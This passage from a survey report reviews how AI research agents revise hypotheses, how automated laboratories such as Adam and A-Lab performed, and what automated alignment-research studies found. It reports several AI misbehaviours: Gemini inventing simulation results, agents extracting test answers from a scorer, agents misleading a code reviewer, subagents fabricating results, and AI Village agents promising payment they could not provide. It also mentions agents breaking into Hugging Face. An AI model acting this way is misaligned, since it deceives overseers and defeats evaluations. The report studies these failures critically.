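In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on one another in complicated ways, and no formula gives the probability of a result. The standard solution is a simulation that draws many random proteins of each kind, calculates the probability of the observed result for each protein, and averages these probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this without a hint. It had no means of running the simulation, but it wrote as though it had and reported probabilities as if they were its results.

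The table shows its answers after two experiments in one such world. The calculator's figures come from a simulation, so they are not exact either.

| Protein | Calculator | Gemini, reasoning only | Gemini, told not to simulate | Gemini with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
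| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Gemini's invented simulation assigned 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it stopped inventing results and reasoned from averages, but it assigned zero to two proteins whose combined true probability was 42%. That mistake is particularly bad in sequential testing because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

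When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and matched the calculator, both in this example and across the full set of runs. Gemma 4 31B recognised that it could not run code and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing a simulation. The account of Gemini's reasoning relies on Google's summary, because the company does not release the full text, but the wrong numbers appear in the answer itself.

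A reader of the agent's report would have had trouble noticing that no simulation took place, because the method was right and the figures looked like simulation output. A record of the tool calls would have shown this, which is a good reason to keep such records separately from the agent's account.

### Building revision into the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues are pessimistic about using scaffolds to make agents revise their beliefs when they don't do so unprompted. They gave each language model a set of questions to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and size of the problem for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

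That last figure is based on two scaffolds that run the same loop, keep the same running history, offer the same tools, and differ mainly in how the model writes a tool call. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they left out scaffolds that plan, summarise or divide the work among several agents. With only three models in the study, it is also hard to separate "reasoning ability" from anything else that made one model better than another.

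Takahara and Mizoguchi tried a scaffold that differs much more, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which is the registry of hypotheses and probabilities described at the start of this report. They compared it with an agent that plans, acts and replans, using the same model (GPT-5.5), the same computing tools and the same question about crystal structures, with three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating a belief. Agents using the protocol usually changed a probability after getting new evidence, and often then reached a verdict.

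The contrast arises partly because the protocol provides a tool for changing a probability and the planning agent had no equivalent. The planning agent could have taken evidence into account without saying so. But the registry contains some real revisions. In a study of double perovskites, a family of crystals, an agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Another hypothesis started at 0.45 and rose to 0.83 after two tests.

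However, no hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that this could mean the agent gave high priors only to ideas that deserved them, or that it never tested those ideas severely. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, above the 0.8 needed for a verdict of "supported", so they could get that verdict without becoming more probable. The agent also decided for itself whether each piece of evidence was sound. The comparison covers how the agents worked and doesn't show that the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

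How fully the agent followed the protocol depended on the model. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and reached a conclusion on every one. GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left 36% open. GPT-4.1 proposed 4.0, and in one of its three runs it proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never connected the results to any of the hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues describe this same failure, which the agent's scaffold was designed to prevent.

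#### Competing causal models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, measured whether agents reached the right answer, and found that a scaffold can make a very large difference. Their agent keeps several rival hypotheses at once, each written as a structural causal model, which is a set of equations giving each variable in terms of the things that cause it. Such a model predicts what will happen if the experimenter changes something. In each round the agent goes through these steps:

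1. For each hypothesis, it works out what hidden causes would best explain the data so far.
2. It looks for an experiment on which the hypotheses disagree as much as possible.
3. It records each hypothesis's prediction before running the experiment.
4. It compares the predictions with the result and writes down, in words, what each hypothesis got wrong.
5. It makes the smallest change to each hypothesis that would fix the fault, trying new parameter values before new causes.
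6. It discards any revised hypothesis that no longer fits the earlier data.

In one simulated world, objects attracted each other by a law the agent had to discover. In round 9, its formula had the force weakening in proportion to distance. This overestimated the pull at medium distances, and by round 30 the agent had added a factor that made the force fade faster. Errors remained at very short distances, so by round 59 it had changed how distance entered the formula, which then matched the true law.

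On a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, an ordinary agent running GPT-5.5 found the law on 7% of first attempts, compared with 56% with EvoSCM. In another test, agents had to work out which genes regulate which others. With GPT-5.6-Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026, the ordinary agent recovered the complete network 19% of the time and EvoSCM 77%. The ordinary agent still got most of the individual links right. EvoSCM also did best on all 14 tasks in a search for new materials, though on some of them only about 5% of its candidates met the requirements.

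Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the method, still using GPT-5.5, and scored how well the agent explained each physical world.

| Version | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Full method with six hypotheses | 75% |
| Free rewriting instead of structured changes | 71% |
| One hypothesis instead of six | 63% |
| Ordinary agent | 52% |
| Hypotheses in plain text instead of causal models | 48% |
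| Experiments picked at random | 47% |

The structured procedure for revising hypotheses added only four points. Writing the hypotheses as equations and choosing experiments that distinguish between them mattered far more, and without either one the method did slightly worse than the ordinary agent. This suggests that GPT-5.5 can revise a hypothesis fairly well without much guidance if the hypothesis is precise enough to be falsified and the experiment could falsify it.

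These worlds are simulations that run on equations, which suits a method that writes hypotheses as equations. Zhao and colleagues suggest next trying noisy measurements, costly experiments and problems whose answers are unknown.

#### When a scaffold stops helping

The value of a scaffold can also disappear as models improve. BED-LLM, a recent scaffold for 20 Questions, asks the model only small questions, such as whether a given animal swims. A separate program does the rest, including choosing the question with the highest expected information gain. Filbry and colleagues compared it with a single prompt that told the model to list up to ten possible animals, think of up to ten questions, and ask the most informative one. With three recent reasoning models, the single prompt did as well as the scaffold and sometimes better.

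The single prompt still tells the model which procedure to follow, so some of the scaffold has moved into the instructions. Also, 20 Questions is a familiar game about familiar animals, so a model can easily think of good candidates, whereas EvoSCM's gains came in worlds with unfamiliar laws. Scaffolds seem to help most with what a model does not yet do by itself. Two versions of the same loop, like those Ríos-García and colleagues compared, may not add anything the model lacks.

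Filbry and colleagues suggest using a lighter scaffold rather than none. It would let the model reason and run code but keep an explicit record of the model's beliefs, so that they stay consistent from one conversation to the next and people can inspect them.

### Why both findings can be right

In ProteinWorld, the prompt lists every hypothesis, its prior and the formulas for the likelihoods. The agent has to report new probabilities after each experiment, which only requires calculation. In the ion task, the agent can look up which ions are possible and what colours their flames and precipitates have, but it has to work out which combinations of ions would give the results it sees. It also has to notice when a result contradicts its current guess and stop what it was doing, without being asked for its updated beliefs.

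In a water-plant version of ProteinWorld, the controller would receive the numbers 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 with a "low" sample, and would be asked for the posterior. In a water-plant version of the ion task, the word "low" would appear in a log among hundreds of pump readings while the controller was ordering a new sensor. A system that does the first task perfectly could still do very badly at the second.

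The results from 20 Questions fit this explanation. In that game, the model supplies its own hypotheses and likelihoods but still has to state its beliefs when asked. Reasoning models did worse there than in ProteinWorld, though much better than models without reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the games also differ in length and in the number of candidates. A result from Zhao and colleagues also supports the explanation. Qwen 3.6, a smaller open-weight model, never discovered a physical law by itself, but it succeeded on 40% of first attempts when given the causal models that GPT-5.6-Sol had developed, so it could use a good hypothesis that it was unable to find.

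The age of the models could also explain some of the difference. Ríos-García and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, while the strongest results in ProteinWorld came from models that can reason at length before answering. The older models in the ProteinWorld tests did no better than guessing. In the trace study, the model with the best scores revised its hypotheses most often. But GPT-5.5 is newer than all of these models, and in an ordinary scaffold it found few physical laws and recorded no changes of belief. The newest systems in this report, the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that searched employment data for a publishable finding, noticed their results but had a different fault, which was that they chose among them.

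Part of the conflict may also come from the measurements. Scoring a probability requires no information about how the model reached it. A graph made from a trace includes only what the agent wrote down, so it can miss that a result changed the agent's plan.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all of these explanations on the same problem. The ion task would suit it because researchers could run the simulator in advance for every candidate to get the likelihoods a Bayesian calculator needs. In half of the runs, they would give the agent a complete table of what each ion does in each test, not just the colours it can already look up. They would also ask the agent for its probabilities after every result in half of the runs with the table and half of those without. They would run all four conditions with both an older and a newer model.

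Partway through each run, a result should rule out the agent's leading candidate. The main measure would be whether the agent then drops that candidate and whether its next test is one the calculator would also rate highly. The researchers could score this without interpreting the agent's text. They could still make graphs from the traces to see how well the graphs match the agent's behaviour.

| Main obstacle | What the experiment should find |
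|---|---|
| Working out the likelihoods | The table helps a lot, and asking for probabilities adds little |
| Noticing that a result matters | Asking helps a lot, even without the table |
| Older models | The newer model changes course in all four conditions |
| The labelling of traces | Agents change course, but their graphs still show unused evidence |

The experiment would need few runs. If agents change course 30% of the time in one condition and 60% in another, about 42 runs per condition would detect the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance threshold. Eight combinations would take fewer than 350 runs, compared with the 25,000 that Ríos-García and colleagues already carried out.

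The existing scaffolds can't settle the question because they change several things together. Under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent has to state probabilities, keep a record, apply thresholds for verdicts and follow instructions to be disciplined about hypotheses, and any of these could account for the protocol's effect. If asking for probabilities is enough, the remedy would be one extra question after each result. If the table is necessary, a designer would have to supply likelihoods, and there may be no reliable source for them for an unsolved problem.

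## Results from automated laboratories and research agents

Researchers know the answer to a controlled test before the agent starts, but nobody knows the answer to a real investigation in advance, so someone has to check the agent's conclusion afterwards. The value of a reported discovery therefore depends on who supplied the hypotheses, what the system did without help, who checked the result, and what they found.

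### Adam and the yeast genes

Adam was a robot scientist at Aberystwyth University in Wales that worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that certain chemical reactions take place in yeast and that an enzyme must drive each one, but for some of these enzymes they didn't know which gene was responsible. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), Ross King and colleagues describe how Adam looked for the missing genes:

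1. It searched a logical model of yeast's metabolism for reactions with no known gene.
2. It found genes that make the same enzyme in other species, then looked for similar sequences in yeast. Each match became a hypothesis that this gene makes that enzyme.
3. It chose a strain of yeast that lacked the gene, and nutrients that should affect the strain's growth if the hypothesis was true.
4. Its robots grew that strain and ordinary yeast, with and without the nutrients, and measured how fast each grew.
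5. Its software tested whether the growth differed as predicted.

Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, while technicians refilled its supplies and removed its waste. Its hypotheses all had the same form and came from a model and databases that people had built, but within those limits it ran the whole cycle unaided. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and King and colleagues report that its growth data confirmed 12 new hypotheses at the 5% level.

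Growth is indirect evidence of what a gene does, because removing a gene can slow a strain's growth for many reasons. The researchers therefore tested some of Adam's conclusions by hand. They purified the proteins produced by three genes that Adam had linked to an enzyme yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, and confirmed in laboratory assays that these proteins drove the predicted reaction. They also found in the literature that other biologists had already published strong evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam was right about what these genes do, but had treated them as unknown because its database was incomplete.

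### A-Lab

Novelty was a much bigger problem for A-Lab, an automated laboratory that makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of the 58 it attempted.

The targets were compounds that calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database, predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray pattern of the product, and another program used the pattern to estimate how much of the product was the target. If the target made up half of the product or less, an active-learning program proposed a new recipe. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and active learning produced the other six.

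In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and other chemists outside the project checked every reported product and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable and judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a disordered structure.

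Suppose, for example, that the calculations predict a crystal in which magnesium and iron atoms alternate in fixed positions. The same atoms can also share those positions at random, and chemists may have known the random version for decades. Both crystals produce the same strong peaks in an X-ray pattern, but the ordered one also produces some weak extra peaks. If the sample is the random version, a program that checks the pattern only against the ordered crystal can match the strong peaks and report a good fit without detecting that the weak ones are missing.

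As with the blocked pipe at the water plant, the true explanation was not on the list. Whenever the software wrongly identified a powder as mostly the target, A-Lab recorded a success and stopped looking for a better recipe, so no later experiment would have exposed the mistake.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did run for 17 days, and most of their attempts yielded a product of some kind. Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the published patterns without remaking the powders, so the identity of some products is still uncertain. The A-Lab paper's original title included the words "novel materials", but *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) cites it under a title with "inorganic materials" instead.

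### Language models in the laboratory

A-Lab used language models only to suggest recipes. In a newer system, a general-purpose model ran the whole investigation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports the results of connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extracts, without living cells, and GPT-5's task was to find a cheaper mixture.

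People chose the goal and the protein for the experiments in Ginkgo Bioworks' autonomous laboratory. GPT-5 proposed hypotheses, designed the experiments and interpreted the data, while robots moved the liquids, kept the mixtures warm and measured the results. Blotnick reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement* that the system tested 36,000 mixtures in six rounds with "minimal human input".

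The companies' own preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a cost per gram of protein 40% below the previous best and a 27% higher yield per litre. R&D World puts the new cost at $422 per gram, which implies a previous best of about $700, and says the work took six months.

The protein was fluorescent, so the laboratory could measure how much it had made by how brightly the mixture glowed. This makes the gain easier to believe than a claim about a new crystal. It is less clear how far the gain extends to other proteins or how much of it is due to GPT-5. The gain was measured against the best published mixture, which an ordinary optimisation program might also have beaten with 36,000 attempts on the same robots.

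Other systems propose hypotheses, and people run the experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, at Stanford University, used the company's agent Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration.

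Peltz's cell experiments were a real test of whether the drugs work in the laboratory, but they are only weak evidence that Co-Scientist chose better than Peltz did. If two of the five drugs were going to work and the choices had been random, both would have been on Co-Scientist's list three times in ten.

In the other example, the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. Within two days, its top suggestion was the explanation that his team had spent most of a decade establishing but had not published. It proposed that genetic elements in the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. However, Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take the tails, and *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given Co-Scientist that paper. The agent still had to infer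 that the tails let the elements move between species, but this was a much smaller step than a decade of work suggests.

### Automated weak-to-strong research

Research on AI systems themselves needs no robots, since a computer can run every experiment. Agents have also achieved some of their most impressive scores in this field. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers simulate this by training a strong model using only a weak model's answers, then measuring how far the strong model can surpass the weak one.

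The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct training answers − weak teacher's score).

The PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75%, and the strong model would reach 80% when trained on correct answers.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, training models and sharing their results on a forum. They reached 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000. Humans had chosen the problem, prepared the data and given each agent a different, vague starting direction. When the agents weren't given different directions, they soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

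The agents worked for 800 hours, compared with 112 for two people working eight hours a day for a week. The people tuned old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably too high.

#### Gaming the score

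The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the answers.
- Some trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
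- Some extracted the test answers from the scoring program by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. They picked the five questions they were least sure of.

Extracting the answers was a well-designed experiment, like the one with the paper and the camera. But the agents learned about the test set from it, and nothing about how to supervise a strong model.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, says the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries.

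#### Transfer to other settings

Testing the methods on other subjects is a better check. Wen and colleagues did this with two of the methods, which they had developed on data about which of two chat replies people prefer. They allowed the settings to change but not the methods.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

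The best method scored 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline, so it evidently had some real effect. The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. The researchers suspect they measured the larger model's preferences too crudely, and add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to develop them.

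### Ten alignment failures

The next study guarded against many of these problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, going through the same steps for each method:

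1. An agent read a survey of earlier work and the results so far, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper explaining the method. The program froze this text before any results came in, so the agent could not change its reasons afterwards.
3. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected it if it used test data, copied a stronger model or differed from the paper.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes.
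5. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests, and disqualified it if its general ability had clearly fallen.

The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero. On one more test, which the researchers kept secret, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one test, the gains did not carry over.

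For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit one idea without trying it, while the agents could learn from one result before choosing the next method.

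They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. The secret test and the simulated conversations are more trustworthy because the agents could not aim at them. (The researchers did use the secret test to choose which methods to try in the conversations and on larger models.)

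A monitor searched all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and might not recognise some kinds of cheating.

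A smaller experiment was closer to what AI companies might do in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. Here the agent optimised for the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score, and Anthropic's full training covers more than the ten failures.

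Another version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The narrowing is fair because the agents had tests for every failure they were asked to fix. Chen and colleagues note that without such tests the agents would have no score to improve.

### Open questions in AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions with no score. These were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables was given. The agents had to write a conference-quality paper on each question without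 seeing the original, and the original authors graded the results.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, and rented processors for experiments. Each did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced a complete document. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for clearer writing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

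Both authors rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

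A negative result from a small experiment is weak evidence against an idea. Suppose the idea has a 50% chance of being right, and the experiment would give a positive result 30% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a negative result lowers the probability that the idea is right only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.475), or 42%, so it makes more sense to run a larger experiment than to abandon the idea.

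The agents obtained reviews from other AI systems throughout, and across fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. This resembles the failure to revise beliefs that other researchers found in traces, but on the scale of a whole project. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

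However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, which may have biased them. The scaffold may also have limited the agents. Kirgis and colleagues reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw many of the same faults, although this agent found a dataset with real changes in it. It used up its whole budget in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

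Chen and colleagues used the same model but got very different results. Their agents received a score after every half-hour experiment, so they could make progress by trying many methods and keeping whatever worked. An agent working on an open question has to decide for itself what would count as an answer and whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong. The scores may not fully explain the difference, because Kirgis's agents also faced a higher standard. They had to satisfy people who had worked on the question for months, while Chen's had to beat untested proposals.

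### Validation as the bottleneck

Google DeepMind argues in an article that agents have made hypotheses abundant and cheap, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Even in an automated laboratory, cells need time to grow and reactions need time to finish, and such laboratories suit only some fields. The company has an interest here, since it builds agents and is investing in automated laboratories, but the basic point is hard to dispute.

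Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and 10% of its ideas are right, so it confirms two. If an agent gives it 10,000 ideas instead of 100, the laboratory will still confirm two unless the agent can also pick out the better ones. If the agent's selection raises the share of tested ideas that are right to 20%, the laboratory will confirm four. An agent that ranks ideas well is therefore much more useful to this laboratory than one that produces a lot of them.

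Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions because a computer can check many of the results. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, for example, solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week. But Thang Luong, who led that work, expects "proof indigestion" as systems produce results faster than people can review them.

The experiments in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) show how much depends on validation, though the paper doesn't call it the bottleneck. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built an agent called Albert to investigate five virtual worlds, each with about five invented rules. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world, but it found at most three in each of the physics, ecology and genetics worlds, whether it used GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

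These scores count correct rules and ignore false ones, so an agent that finds three rules and invents two gets the same score as one that finds three and invents none. Each score is also the best of three runs, which makes an unreliable agent look better than it is. In early trials, some agents read the logs of previous runs, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run.

In a separate task, Albert searched for the best mixture of 40 compounds, using noisy measurements. The final score was based on the mixture's true quality, so a good agent had to measure a promising mixture again before submitting it, rather than trust one lucky reading. However, every experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. When allowed to write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best mixtures on average but used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

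Wen and colleagues describe a different bottleneck, one that faster robots would not remove. Their experiments were cheap to run, but it was difficult to design a score that agents could improve without gaming it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard to check, agents may produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Even if no agent intended to deceive, this could leave people confident in an unsafe system.

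### Cheap checks and contained failures

| System | Source of the hypotheses | Who checked | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam, using a model and databases built by people | Its builders, by hand | The tested conclusions held, but some were already known |
| A-Lab | Targets from calculations, recipes from software | Outside chemists, from the X-ray data | No new materials |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | GPT-5 | The companies, by measuring fluorescence | 40% lower cost for one protein |
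| Co-Scientist on liver scarring | Co-Scientist | Peltz, in human liver cells | Two of three drugs worked |
| Wen and colleagues' agents | Claude, from vague starting directions | The researchers, on new data and a larger model | Good on mathematics, mixed on coding, no clear gain in production |
| Chen and colleagues' agents | Claude | The researchers, on a secret test and in simulated conversations | Improvement on all ten failures in the secret test |
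| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | Claude, for questions set by people | The authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |

The clearest successes are in problems where a system can measure its results quickly and cheaply, and where the measurement closely reflects the outcome people want. Fluorescence closely tracks the amount of a fluorescent protein. An X-ray pattern is just as quick to obtain, but identifying a new material from it takes much more interpretation. A-Lab's fast cycle and regular feedback could not make up for a measurement that failed to distinguish new compounds from known ones.

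Failures also did little harm. A bad mixture wasted some chemicals, and a bad training method wasted half an hour on one processor. Even when agents extracted test answers, they damaged only the experiment. These systems could therefore try thousands of things that did not work. The harm was limited mostly by the setting, so these results are weak evidence of how carefully the agents would behave if their experiments could hurt someone. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had open access to the internet, and one of them saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository.

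Quick tests aren't always safe. A test at the water plant could quickly show whether a higher dose raises the sensor's reading, but a mistake would affect people's tap water. Safe experiments can also be slow, as with Peltz's liver cells. A system that has done well when tests were both quick and safe has not yet shown that it can do well when they are slow or unsafe.

### A selected sample

Published results make these systems look more capable than they are, partly because researchers mostly publish what worked. Wen and colleagues observe that ideas that looked promising but failed usually go unreported. If 30 laboratories try an agent and it succeeds in three, readers may see three successes and no failures. Research agents also report their own results selectively.

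Developers also choose the problems their systems work on. Anthropic says it deliberately picked one that was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single objective score. That is a sensible place to start, but success on such a problem is a poor guide to how systems will perform on problems without such a score.

Acceptance by a conference doesn't solve this either. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many machine-written papers, announce the ones that get in and never mention the rest. The AI Scientist v2 paper does disclose that three papers were submitted to a workshop and one was accepted. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

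A program can at least record every attempt an agent makes, so a complete count is possible. Chen and colleagues' count of 1,601 methods is much more informative than a description of the ten best would have been. A count of the problems on which developers have tried their agents would be even more useful, but companies have little reason to publish one.

Failures can also be a selected sample. Kirgis and colleagues chose the questions, and they disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. Two papers are also a very small sample. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, two attempts would both fail about half the time.

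## Systems that learn by acting among people

A system that learns by dealing with people can mislead them or waste their money, whereas failed laboratory experiments usually do little harm. People's reactions also become the system's next data. Much of the evidence about such systems comes from watching a few of them at work. A single case can prove that a failure is possible, and a good record shows how it happened. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that many had joined mainly to learn how their test was scored. But a case can't show how often a failure happens, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. It also can't show what would have prevented the failure unless somebody repeats the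 events with one thing changed.

### An experiment without its conditions

AI Village is a public project that gives language-model agents their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. In one trial, its organisers asked six agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. AI Village's *Research Robots* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and worked for 30 hours over two weeks.

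AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes how AI agents chose to study how much people trust recommendations from AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the day-by-day account, which may contain errors. It describes a 3 × 3 × 2 design with 18 conditions and five scenarios for each, which required 90 versions of the material. The agents calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition.

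The agents had no means of carrying out this plan. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented rooms, time slots and human experimenters. The organisers worried that the agents would promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval that they could not provide, so they asked them to reconsider the design. GPT-5 separately wrote a survey that falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but never sent it to anyone.

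Claude Opus 4.1 then built a simpler online survey, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 recruited people through a Twitter post and emails, which went mostly to addresses it had made up. The survey got 39 responses, heavily skewed towards male graduates aged 25 to 34.

When Opus exported the data, it found no record of which condition each person had been in. The survey had collected the last digit of each person's birth year so that the agents could assign people to conditions, but no agent had built the step that used it. A single digit has only ten values, so it could not have selected among 18 conditions anyway. With no groups to compare, the agents reported, with good reason, that the error was unrecoverable and ruled out further analysis, so they learned nothing about trust from the experiment.

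The agents did worse at explaining problems with their own tools. Links to their shared documents kept failing, and they blamed Google Drive. o3 spent most of the trial on a list of 26 supposed bugs, and claimed that links stopped working after the sixth use. The organisers think the agents were probably corrupting the links when they shortened their notes to fit the model's memory. One agent pointed out that the error message meant the address was wrong, but the agents were still documenting the "bug" in the final hours. They could have tested the organisers' explanation by comparing a broken link with the original, character by character.

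The organisers paid for the survey account and reminded the agents that they could use email and Twitter, so the 39 responses don't measure what the agents could do alone. This was also a single run, with models that are now more than a year old.

### Project Vend

A shop gives an agent more regular feedback than a survey does, because every sale has a price and a cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves.

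The agent's prices and messages give some idea of what it believed about its customers and how it responded to evidence:

| Evidence | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells for $15 online | Said it would keep the request in mind |
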